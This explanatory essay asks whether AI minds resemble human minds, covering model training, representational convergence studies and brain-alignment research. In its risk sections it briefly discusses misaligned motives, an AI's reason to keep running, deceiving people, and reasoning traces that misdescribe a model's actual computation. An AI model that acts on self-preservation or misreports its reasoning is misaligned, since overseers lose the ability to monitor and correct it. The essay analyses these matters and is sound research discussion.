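# Are human and AI minds alike, and does the case for AI risk depend on it?

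## What it means for two minds to be alike

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes advanced AI as an alien intellect. He says the process that produces it is so different from the one behind human intelligence that nobody can assume it follows human principles. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, find today's AI assistants "shockingly human-like".

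The disagreement mixes the question of whether AI systems resemble human minds, and do so more as they improve, with the question of whether advanced AI is dangerous. Some people fear AI because it might share human ambition, some because it might lack human feeling, and others think the danger is much the same either way. To work out who is right, we need to understand how these systems are made and be careful about what "alike" means.

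### How a language model is made

Most of the debate concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input, layer after layer, to compute an output. The input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The output is a probability for every token that might come next. The largest models have more than a trillion parameters. An automatic procedure, not a programmer, sets the parameters by repeatedly adjusting them in small steps to improve some score. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual phases of this training, which differ mainly in what the score rewards.

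In pretraining, the score rewards prediction. The procedure tries to make this sum as large as possible:

L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i in a text, the k tokens before it are the context, and Θ is the set of parameters. The sum grows when the network gives a higher probability to the token the writer actually used. Training texts run to trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code, most of them written by people. Predicting these texts well takes considerable ability. For example, Marks and colleagues point out that a network needs some understanding of how multiplication works to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28.

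Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks. Developers usually begin by training it on examples of instructions and good responses. They then use preference tuning, in which people or another model judge which of several responses is better. A second network learns to predict those judgements, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that this network scores highly. For mathematics and programming, a program can replace the judge. The model makes several attempts at a problem, the program checks each one, for example by running the code, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that passed.

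This last method is a form of reinforcement learning, which strengthens any behaviour that earns reward. The checking program bases the reward on the result, whether or not a person would have approached the problem that way. Pretraining, by contrast, pulls a network towards the patterns of human writing.

### Four levels of likeness

Two minds can behave alike, including in the errors they make. They can have similar representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode what they take in. They can use the same processes to produce an ability, and they can have the same motives.

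Behaviour is the easiest to compare, because it only requires giving both minds the same test. For example, psychologists tell children a story about Maxi, whose chocolate is moved from the blue cupboard to the green one while he is away, and ask where he will look for it. Children who understand that others can hold false beliefs say the blue one. Language models pass many tests of this sort. Errors often reveal more than successes, because two solvers who are always right give the same answers even if they work differently. Marks and colleagues mention models with advanced mathematical ability that still say 9.11 is larger than 9.9, a mistake a mathematician would be unlikely to make.

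Human-sounding behaviour is also weaker evidence of an underlying likeness to humans when it comes from a language model, because the model learned it by imitating people. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, illustrates this difficulty with pain. When an animal shows signs of pain, nobody supposes that it learned them by imitating other creatures in pain.

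Comparing representations requires looking inside the network. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular fact off the network's internal activity. In a study that van Duijn and colleagues review, Zhu and colleagues gave two fairly small models stories like Maxi's. Their probes could read off what the character believed separately from what was true. When the researchers pushed the models' activity along the directions the probes had found, the models' answers changed. This second step matters because a network can carry information that it never uses.

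An AI may represent something accurately but in terms unfamiliar to us. Li and colleagues trained a network only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, and it learned to encode the state of the whole board. Nanda and colleagues later showed that a simple linear probe could recover the board, but only if the pieces were labeled "mine" and "yours" rather than "black" and "white", the labels anyone watching a game would have used.

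The level of process concerns how a system gets from question to answer. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the neuroscientist David Marr's scheme to language models. Marr distinguished the problem a system solves from the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out that procedure. Because many procedures can solve the same problem, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a dispute over what language models can teach linguists, grants that models and people differ in important ways. It also points to parallels between the representations that linguists posit and those that emerge in networks.

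A model named Centaur shows how closely a system can match human behaviour without matching the process behind it. Its makers further trained a language model on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts human behaviour on unfamiliar tasks better than models designed for those tasks. Yet it often still fits people's choices when researchers remove the task instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it does not use their meaning. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, conclude that Centaur is at most "weakly equivalent" to human thinking, a term from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn for systems that give the same outputs from the same inputs. Pylyshyn's strong equivalence also requires the same step-by-step procedure and the same basic operations. Richardson and colleagues think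 this is too much to ask of a computer and a brain, and propose a looser standard based on features such as trial, failure and revision. Whether two minds count as alike therefore depends a good deal on how finely one describes their processes, because two systems may both try, fail and revise without having a single step in common.

A system's motives are what it tends to pursue across many situations. Two minds can be alike at the other levels and still have different motives. An auditor and an embezzler, for example, may read a ledger with the same concepts and do the same sums but have opposite aims.

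A language model can give the answer a person would give, and explain it as a person would, but reach it by a different method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced the activity that led to its answer, 95. One path through the network computed a rough size for the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, however, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do sums without any such guide.

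The model gives the answer and explanation a person might give, but it doesn't do the arithmetic the way it describes. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, and the researchers warn that some of what it shows may come from the tool itself. The model's mistaken account of its own arithmetic may be one of its more humanlike traits, because people also misdescribe their own thinking. In classic experiments that van Duijn and colleagues cite, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

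Comparisons between human and AI minds easily go wrong in both directions. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, draws on more than a century of arguments about animals. The familiar mistake is anthropomorphism, reading human traits into a creature on thin evidence. Buckner worries more about what he calls anthropofabulation, the bias of measuring the machine against a flattering and partly invented picture of human thought. Critics may undercount a child's examples, for instance, when they complain that networks need millions where a child needs one. An infant who handles a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles and replays the experience in sleep, which Buckner reckons might fairly count as tens of thousands of examples.

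### The space of possible minds

How alike two minds seem also depends on which other minds they are compared with. In 1984 the computer scientist Aaron Sloman published a paper on "the structure of the space of possible minds", which Ball (2022) quotes at length. Sloman wanted to drop the idea of a single boundary between things with minds and things without. Infants, adults, chimpanzees, mice and machines differ in many separate ways, and Sloman expected a map of those differences to show "not two but many extremes". Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, also includes extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build.

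In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that humans occupy a tiny dot in the space of possible minds because they all share one brain architecture, while "artificial intelligence" refers to a vastly larger region. Even if we count only minds whose design fits into a trillion bits, there are up to 2 to the power of a trillion designs. The claim that all minds do X then has that many chances to be false, and the claim that some mind does X has that many chances to be true. Yudkowsky advised readers to resist generalizing about "all minds" or "no minds", and to be suspicious of any forecast that rests on imagining oneself in the machine's place.

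The count shows that little follows from calling something a "mind". But developers use a handful of training methods and start from human writing, rather than drawing designs at random, so the count does not show that the systems they build lie far from the human dot. Finding out how far away they are requires measurement.

If minds differ in many ways at once, "smarter than humans" may not mean very much. The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes this objection in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus on a single scale of intelligence. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Kelly thinks human intelligence occupies a small part of the space of possible minds and that AI will fill other parts. He means "alien" as a compliment,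 because he expects minds that think differently to solve problems that people cannot.

Kelly is right that minds can't be ranked on a single scale, but this supports less than the essay claims, because one mind can still be ahead of another on every dimension, or on all the ones that matter in a particular contest. A chess program can win at chess without being able to write poetry. Pachocki likewise says that to be dangerous, an AI has to surpass people in enough respects, which may be far fewer than all of them. Kelly also lists five assumptions behind the fear of a takeover, all of them about ability rather than what an AI would want: that AI is getting smarter exponentially, that it will be general-purpose like us, that silicon can hold human intelligence, that intelligence has no limit, and that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

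### Two claims that people run together

The convergence claim is that AI systems become more like human minds as they become more capable. This trend could hold for representations but not for motives. Given Kelly's objection, anyone who tests the claim also has to say which capabilities they mean.

The dependence claim is that the case for AI risk works only if AI minds resemble human ones or, in the opposite version, only if they do not. Because this is a claim about the logic of an argument, measuring a network cannot settle it.

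Human and AI minds could be alike without AI being dangerous, and AI could be dangerous without the two being alike. Evidence about likeness affects the case for AI risk only through arguments that rely on it. One argument for risk is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running, since it can achieve nothing once it stops. This argument doesn't depend on human traits, so proof that human and AI minds are alike would not strengthen or weaken it. But good evidence that AI motives are nothing like ours would refute the argument that AI will inherit a human appetite for power.

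Pachocki thinks AI minds are unlike human minds and dangerous. Kelly also thinks they are unlike human minds, but calls an AI takeover a myth. Marks and colleagues think the two are alike, and expect any dangerous behaviour in AI to grow out of familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment.

### The parts of a risk argument

Most arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe by its own actions require three conditions. Some system must be capable of serious harm. It must have a motive, in the thin sense that it pursues something its developers or users did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. And human control must fail, because people either do not notice the problem in time or cannot stop it. A capable system with no conflicting aim would have no motive of its own to cause harm, although a person with bad intentions could still supply one. A misaligned system with little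 ability could do only minor damage, and if operators can reliably catch and correct a misaligned system, they can fix it before it causes a catastrophe.

Likeness or difference could enter at each point.

| Part | How likeness could add to the danger | How difference could add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system persuades and deceives people with skills from human writing | It has abilities that no person has, so nobody thought to guard against them |
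| Motive | It acts out human ambition or resentment | It lacks the sympathy and restraint that hold most people back |
| Failure of control | Its familiar manner wins more trust than it deserves | Its overseers misread what it is doing and why |

Each entry also has a reassuring counterpart. A system with human motives might have decency among them, and one whose internal concepts match ours should be easier to inspect. The relevant level of likeness also differs between entries. The motive row depends on likeness of motives, and good manners in conversation are poor evidence of that. Control depends heavily on likeness of representations and processes. A developer who monitors a model by reading its written reasoning relies on that reasoning matching the computation, and for 36 + 59 it did not.

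In 2016, the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether progress in neural networks changed the picture of AI that then dominated discussions of risk. His Slate Star Codex post, *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?*, names that picture after the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, an AI was a highly strategic agent that tried to maximise a goal its programmers had given it. The standard example is an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into them. By the time Alexander wrote, neural networks had begun to equal people at recognising speech and faces, and they seemed to do it somewhat as the brain's sensory regions do.

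Alexander described two ways of looking at neural networks. To an engineer, a network that recognises dogs is one more tool. An AI's goals would still have to come from elsewhere, probably from something closer to ordinary programming, and the old worries would still apply. A biologist would notice that the brain uses much the same kind of cell throughout and has no sharp line between perceiving and wanting. If networks can do what the sensory regions do, a slightly altered network might do what the motivational regions do. The result would be a "vague mishmash of desires" like our own, with no single goal to maximise. Alexander observed that people want sex without sacrificing every other aim to it, and an AI might want paperclips in the same moderate way.

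The debate so far has lacked this position, that human and AI minds are alike and that the likeness is somewhat reassuring. Alexander labelled the essay uninformed speculation, and its weak point is the step from similar processes to similar motives. All the evidence for that step comes from animals, whose motives evolution had already shaped. A similar system trained on a different reward might well develop different motives. One reader replied that anyone could train such a network to treat paperclips as the foundation of morality. Alexander answered that it would be good news if people could train an AI into human morality at all. Another reader doubted the likeness itself, because the networks in question resembled the visual cortex, one of the simplest parts of the brain, and not much else.

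Alexander also suggested that an AI could learn right and wrong the way a child learns the word "bird", from a few examples and corrections and without a definition. The worry is that it would learn the wrong lesson and, for example, gather that happiness is good and decide to inject everyone with heroin. Alexander replied that humans do not reason this way, admitted not knowing why, and proposed the question as a research topic.

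## Why different networks may learn the same concepts

Alexander's 2016 essay relied on a rough similarity between image-recognition networks and the brain's sensory regions. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues give a reason to expect such similarities, and more of them as AI improves. They propose that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. A photograph of a dog on a beach and a sentence describing it both carry information about the same scene. A network trained on enough photographs and another trained on enough sentences might therefore learn much the same model of the world. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that things cast on a wall.

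If the hypothesis is right, it somewhat supports the convergence claim at the level of representations. People also model the world from what they see and hear, so networks that approach the best model of that world might come to resemble us. But most of the evidence compares networks with other networks, and extending it to people requires a separate argument.

### Three causes of convergence

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. One is that the more tasks a network has, the fewer ways there are to do them all well. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can rely on ear shape, fur or many other cues. Most of these methods fail once it also has to name breeds, judge distances and find the animal in a cluttered room. Each new task rules out more methods, so two networks that do many tasks well can differ less. Predicting text involves a great many tasks at once.

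Network size may also matter. If a single best scheme exists, a small network may be unable to represent it, and two small networks may learn different approximations to it. Larger networks can represent more functions, so they are more likely to get close to the best scheme, even with different architectures.

A larger network can fit the same data in more ways, so size could also make networks less alike. Huh and colleagues reply that training favours simple solutions. Developers often add a penalty for complexity, but deep networks tend to find simple fits even without one, and the authors expect this tendency to be stronger in larger networks.

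All this applies only to systems with broad and overlapping tasks. A network that predicts the structure of proteins and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common. Huh and colleagues also point out that AI researchers often set out to imitate human reasoning and favour designs that suit the available chips. Networks might therefore become alike because their developers make similar choices, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

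### What the networks would converge on

The paper also works out what the shared representation could be in a world simple enough for a proof. This world is a sequence of separate events, each with one image and one caption, both unique to it. A network receives pairs of observations and learns to tell those that occurred close together in time from those drawn at random. It assigns each observation a vector (a list of numbers). To score a pair, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a measure of their similarity.

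The best possible score is the logarithm of the odds that a pair is real and not random. The real pairs contain a and b with probability P(a, b), and the random pairs contain them with probability P(a)P(b). A perfectly trained network therefore learns

similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

Statisticians call the logarithm on the right the pointwise mutual information of a and b. It is zero when a and b occur together exactly as often as they would by chance, and positive when they occur together more often. Suppose rain and umbrellas each appear in 1% of moments. By chance, they would appear together in 0.01% of moments. If they appear together in 0.5%, the ratio is 50 and its natural logarithm is about 3.9.

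Because every event has one image and one caption, an image of rain and an image of an umbrella appear together exactly as often as their captions do. The formula then gives the same value for both pairs, so the image network and the text network learn the same similarities.

Real data violate these assumptions. Pictures and captions do not match one to one. Huh and colleagues point out that words leave out much of what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to see how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Observations are also noisy, and the world is not divided into separate events. The proof also requires ample data, successful training and probabilities that vary smoothly enough. It covers a method called contrastive learning, whereas language models learn by predicting the next token. Huh and colleagues do cite related results for predictive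 training.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" predicts that networks will agree only as far as their inputs share information. In a preliminary test, language models agreed more with image networks when given longer, more detailed captions.

### Counting shared neighbours

Two networks can't be compared number by number. One may encode a picture as a vector of 768 numbers and another may encode its caption as 3,200, with no correspondence between them. Researchers instead compare which items each network places close together. Huh and colleagues use the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item, they find its k nearest neighbours in both systems and work out what share of them the two systems have in common. The score is the average of these shares:

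score = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Here n is the number of items, and A(i) and B(i) are the sets of k nearest neighbours of item i in the two systems. The upright bars denote the number of items that appear in both sets.

Suppose an image network receives pictures of five things and a text network receives their captions. With k = 2, the neighbours might be these:

| Item | Nearest two in the image network | Nearest two in the text network | Share in common |
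|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | basketball, moon | banana, basketball | 1/2 |
| Banana | orange, moon | orange, basketball | 1/2 |
| Basketball | orange, moon | hoop, orange | 1/2 |
| Hoop | basketball, orange | basketball, orange | 1 |
| Moon | orange, basketball | orange, basketball | 1 |

The image network puts round things together, while the text network puts fruit with fruit and a ball with its hoop. The score is (½ + ½ + ½ + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.7. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that unrelated systems score k/(n − 1) on average, which here is 2/4, or 0.5, so the two networks score only 0.2 above that average. The moon scores 1 only because there were so few items to choose from. With more captions, its neighbours in the text network would probably be planets and tides.

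Huh and colleagues used the score to compare 78 image networks on 1,000 photographs of places, with k = 10. Networks that did well on many other visual tasks had more similar representations than weaker networks did. They then compared image networks with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image networks. The score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference.

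### Correcting the scores

Gröger and colleagues found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Width, the length of a network's vectors, distorts many of the measures that compare two networks' entire layouts, such as the widely used centered kernel alignment (CKA). If the number of test items stays fixed while the vectors grow longer, CKA can drift towards 1, its maximum, whatever the true similarity. Depth can also raise scores. Nobody knows in advance which layers correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck. More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, so their scores could rise even if they were not converging.

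To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their pictures. They repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers, hundreds of times to see what scores chance produces. They set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, count only the part of the real score above it, and rescale the result so that perfect agreement is still 1. In the five-item example, if the threshold were 0.6, the score of 0.7 would shrink to (0.7 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25.

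Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairings of a language model with an image network, on the same kind of Wikipedia data. It lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but barely changed the correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which went from 0.85 to 0.84. All the pairs still agreed more than chance would predict on both measures, but only the agreement about neighbours clearly grew with capability. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on which things are near each other but not on one overall map.

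*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes this division between local and global agreement. The neighbour score depends only on which items are related, whereas CKA also depends on how closely they are related, so a fair comparison needs a global measure that ignores distance. To get one, the researchers joined all 1,024 items in each network into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two trees shared. After the same correction, this overlap also rose with capability. When they also required the shared links to have similar lengths, both the agreement and the trend weakened, for neighbours and trees alike. They concluded that networks converge on relations, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

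However, the tree is less global than it sounds. The shortest tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Unsurprisingly, the tree measure closely tracks a count of shared neighbours, with a correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs.

### What happens with more items

The small number of test items is a bigger problem. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the 1,024 pictures and captions but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. With k = 10, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew to 15 million. In a collection that large, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car might be another car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour of its caption might describe the same model of car seen from any angle. Both neighbours are reasonable, but they belong to different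 picture-caption pairs.

Larger collections make the test harder, but pairs of networks that both worked with images, or both with text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on them, so the added difficulty does not explain the collapse. Image and text networks kept agreeing only when Koepke and colleagues let the neighbourhood grow with the collection, so that it always held the nearest 1% of items. This suggests that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the details differently. The link with capability also survived at the 1% level, but it disappeared with a million items and k = 10.

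This also limits what the two corrected studies can show. Both used about a thousand items, so ten neighbours made up roughly 1% of the collection, and "local" agreement is still fairly coarse. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the growing capacity of models is unlikely to explain agreement by itself, because a representation depends on both the network and the data it receives. The paper adds that researchers have not yet settled what the representations are supposed to be converging on.

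Missing information explains part of the gap between images and text. Koepke and colleagues had an AI model write detailed descriptions of the pictures, and agreement between image and language models rose as the descriptions got longer. But it levelled off at 100 to 250 words, still well below the agreement between two image networks. Language models that read the same descriptions agreed closely with one another. Even within a single category of picture, models from different families ranked the items' similarity in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

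If networks converge as they become more capable, the original trend should continue in newer models. The language models in both corrected studies date from 2022 and 2023. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 models, including much newer ones, and found that the result depended on how they measured capability. On measures close to text prediction, the trend partly continued. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the newer models' agreement with image networks levelled off, and the old trend line predicted their agreement scores less accurately than their own average would have. The test held the image networks fixed, so better image networks might still raise the level at which agreement stops growing, although the largest version they tried did not.

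Together, these studies support a weaker hypothesis than the original. Networks can develop very similar representations when they learn from similar material. Those that learn from different kinds of material represent broad categories similarly, but nobody has shown that the details also become more alike as the networks become more capable.

### From networks to people

People learn from sight, touch, sound and speech, in a body that has needs. If the kind of input matters as much as Koepke and colleagues found, we can infer little about whether language models agree with us from their agreement with each other. Koepke and colleagues borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term Umwelt for the world as a particular organism perceives it. For example, a tick senses differences in temperature, while a bat senses echoes.

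None of the three proposed causes guarantees that networks will learn humanlike concepts either. Larger networks may get closer to the best scheme for their tasks, but the human brain may not be close to it. In that case, networks could become more like us as they grow, then less like us as they grow further.

There is some direct evidence that networks' representations resemble people's. Huh and colleagues built one map of colours from how often pairs of colours appear within a few pixels of each other in photographs, and others from how language models encode colour words. These maps roughly matched a standard chart of how similar colours look to people. Colour is a favourable case, though, because people name colours by how they look, and those names were in the models' training text. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) interpret 25 brain-scanning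 studies as support for the hypothesis.

Similar structure also does not show what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this objection and connects it to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a pattern of activity appears whenever a network receives a picture of a dog or a blurry picture of a fox. The pattern might mean "dog", with the fox as a mistake, or it might mean "dog or blurry fox". Finding the same pattern in a second network would not show which meaning is correct, because both networks might have learned the same accidental regularity. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to take into account how networks use their representations in tasks.

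### Concepts that people may lack

Two networks could also share a distinction that people have no concept for. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) calls such distinctions xeno-representations. In the paper, M is the set of all distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H is the set of those that people can adequately match to their own concepts. The xeno-representations are the rest, M ∖ H, which may be empty.

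A concept doesn't qualify just because it is new. Nobody has met a mermaid, but people understand one as a combination of a woman and a fish. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. "Violated expectation" roughly describes all four, but the feature might represent something more exact that no human concept captures.

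Their formal argument is that if a network has infinitely many possible internal states, some of its properties cannot be described. Any set of states counts as a property, such as the set of states in which the model is processing a plural noun. Every description that people can write, whether in words, mathematics or code, is a finite string of symbols, so all possible descriptions could be put in a numbered list. A theorem by the mathematician Georg Cantor shows that an infinite collection of states has too many sets for any numbered list, so some properties must have no description.

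Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states, N, and 2 to the power of N properties. Ten on-off units have 1,024 states and 2 to the power of 1,024 properties, a number with 309 digits. Anyone could in principle describe one of these properties by listing its states, but for a network of realistic size most of the lists would be impossibly long.

The proof is correct, but it is not evidence that any model has alien concepts. If we treat temperature as continuous, the same proof shows that a thermometer has properties nobody can describe. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of the sets it counts are arbitrary and that no network uses them. They count a property as a representation only if the network reliably tracks it and it affects what the network computes. Any distinction that passes this test in a real network can at least be described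 technically, by giving the network's parameters and a procedure for measuring its activity. The important question is whether models use distinctions that researchers can locate but not understand, and counting possible sets cannot answer it.

The paper's observations about research methods are more persuasive. A probe needs labelled examples, so it finds only what somebody thought to label. Even when researchers search without labels, they commonly judge the results by whether people can name them. The many familiar concepts they have found inside language models therefore do not show that the rest is familiar too. However, Pierucci and colleagues expect a substantial overlap with human concepts because these models learn mostly from human writing.

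They propose reversing the usual order of the search. Researchers would first look for an internal pattern that recurs across many prompts, without asking what it means. They would then change the pattern and check for a specific, repeatable effect on the model's output that random changes of the same size do not produce. They would try to interpret the pattern only after that. A good candidate for a xeno-representation would pass the earlier tests, but every attempt to name it would give a weak or unstable answer. So far this is a plan for experiments, and we don't yet know whether trained models use any xeno-representations.

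Even a good candidate might later turn out to have an ordinary meaning, just as the Othello network's board became easy to read once researchers thought of "mine" and "yours". The proposed tests can show that nobody has yet found a name for a pattern, but it is harder to show that people have no concept for it.

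## Whether better models resemble the brain more

Researchers need brain recordings to compare a network's representations with a person's. They usually use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses blood flow to estimate activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels.

### How to score a model against a brain

Of the 25 fMRI studies that López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed, 22 used the same basic method. Researchers give a person and a model the same pictures or sentences and record the activity in both. They then look for a set of weights that turns the model's activity into the brain's. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, choose the weights W that make this quantity as small as possible:

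‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of X holds the model's activity for one picture, and the same row of Y holds the brain's. The first term measures the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which stops the map from fitting noise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers then use the map to predict the brain's responses to new pictures. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses.

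No model could score a perfect 1, because a person's brain responds a little differently each time they see the same picture. Researchers estimate the best achievable score from repeated viewings and often report results as a share of this "noise ceiling". If the ceiling for a voxel is 0.6, a raw correlation of 0.3 is reported as 0.5.

A high score shows that a simple formula can predict the brain's response from the model's activity, but not that the two work in the same way. A barometer might predict which days someone's knee aches, because both respond to the weather. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) give this warning about their own results in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*.

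The score also doesn't penalize a model for encoding things that have no counterpart in the brain. The map can ignore any part of the model's activity that doesn't help predict brain activity, so even a model with many concepts that people lack could score well.

Scores also depend on the experiment. Gokce and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of picture-and-response pairs used to fit the map raised the score by a similar amount, even though the models stayed the same. Scores from different experiments are therefore hard to compare, and the useful evidence comes from studies that give many models the same test.

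### Performance and brain similarity

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, compared 36 language models and 594 vision models with fMRI recordings of four people looking at photographs. The vision models received the same photographs and the language models received captions. The study used CKA, which compares how two systems arrange the same items, instead of fitting a map. For each model, it averaged the scores of the 5% of brain regions that matched best.

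Better models matched the brain more closely. Among language models, the correlation between brain similarity and performance on a combined set of reasoning and knowledge tests was 0.89. Among vision models, the correlation between brain similarity and performance on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the objects in photographs, was 0.53.

However, better models are usually larger, and size alone can raise CKA scores. *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, a 2026 conference presentation by the same researchers, controlled for the number of parameters. The correlations fell to 0.54 for language models and 0.31 for vision models, which means that performance explains about 29% and 10% of the variation that model size does not. The presentation concludes that capability, not parameter count, tracks brain similarity, but the size of the drop suggests that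 both matter.

The language result of 0.89 concerns how models and people encode the content of a scene, not how they process language, because nobody in the scanner was reading or listening. *Alignment between Brains and AI* makes this qualification in its 2026 abstract.

Shen and colleagues also measured how similar some models were to the brain during training. In Pythia, a family of small language models, brain similarity began to rise after about 1% of training and levelled off at about 10%. By then the models had reached only half of their final scores on tests of word prediction and everyday physical reasoning. The vision models reached 85% of their final similarity within the first fifth of training.

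The researchers tested the order more formally with Granger tests, which check whether past values of one quantity improve forecasts of another beyond what the second quantity's own past provides. Past similarity helped predict performance in nine of ten cases, and past performance helped predict similarity in three. The 2025 version suggested that brain-like representations may be a "necessary stepping stone" to ability. The 2026 abstract calls them only an "early-emerging correlate of learning", which is more defensible. A network might learn to tell animals from furniture early on, which could raise its brain similarity at once and its test scores later, without the similarity causing the higher scores.

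The timing also counts against a strong convergence claim. If similarity levels off when a language model has reached half its eventual test scores, the model gains the other half without becoming much more like the brain. Similarly, a study by Hosseini and colleagues, which López-Cardona and colleagues review, found that language models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter, matched the brain about as well as models trained on billions. Further improvements in word prediction did not make the match closer.

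### Size, training and the kind of image

Raugel and colleagues trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision network that learns from unlabelled images, and varied one factor at a time to separate the causes of brain similarity. Comparing finished models cannot separate them, because those models differ in many ways at once. The study compared the eight versions with brain recordings from fMRI and from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields many times a second.

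Training had the largest measured effect. The average score across voxels rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it, and reached half its final value within about 2% of the training run. The best voxel reached 0.45, but the average is low partly because it includes many regions that respond weakly to pictures.

Size mattered much less. The largest network in the comparison had 1.1 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as the smallest, which had 21 million, but it scored only about 11% higher (0.107 compared with 0.096). Most of the improvement was in higher regions such as the prefrontal cortex, and scores changed little in the areas that first process what the eye sees.

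To test whether the kind of image matters, the researchers trained three otherwise identical networks on 10 million images each, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like with training, so some of what the brain encodes can be learned from almost any natural image. But the network trained on everyday photographs scored highest in every brain region they studied. This fits the earlier finding that networks agree most when they learn from similar material. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge a less interesting explanation, which is that the people in the scanner were looking at everyday photographs, so only that network was tested on the kind of image it had trained on. Scanning people while they look at satellite images would help to decide between the two explanations.

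The networks also learned in an order that resembled human development. They came to match early visual areas first and the prefrontal cortex last, and the regions they matched last tended to be those that grow most between infancy and adulthood. All of this evidence comes from one family of networks whose layers already progress from simple features to complex ones.

### Vision models that match or surpass people

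Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that, on three datasets, the most accurate vision models were not the most brain-like. The most accurate models should be the most brain-like if similarity to the brain kept rising with ability.

Brain-Score is a public benchmark that tests models against recordings of neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects. As models became more accurate at classifying ImageNet images, they also predicted these neurons' responses better, until they reached about 70% accuracy. The best models at that level explained roughly half of the variation in the responses. Among more accurate models, the fit became worse.

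In another experiment, researchers recorded from the rear part of this region while monkeys looked at different places in the same picture. This mapped how strongly each part of the picture drove the neurons. Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of models from the public library TIMM. About 30% of them (111) recognised objects as accurately as people, and four did better. As accuracy increased, the models' fit to the neurons again rose and then fell. EVA-02, a superhuman model from 2023, matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

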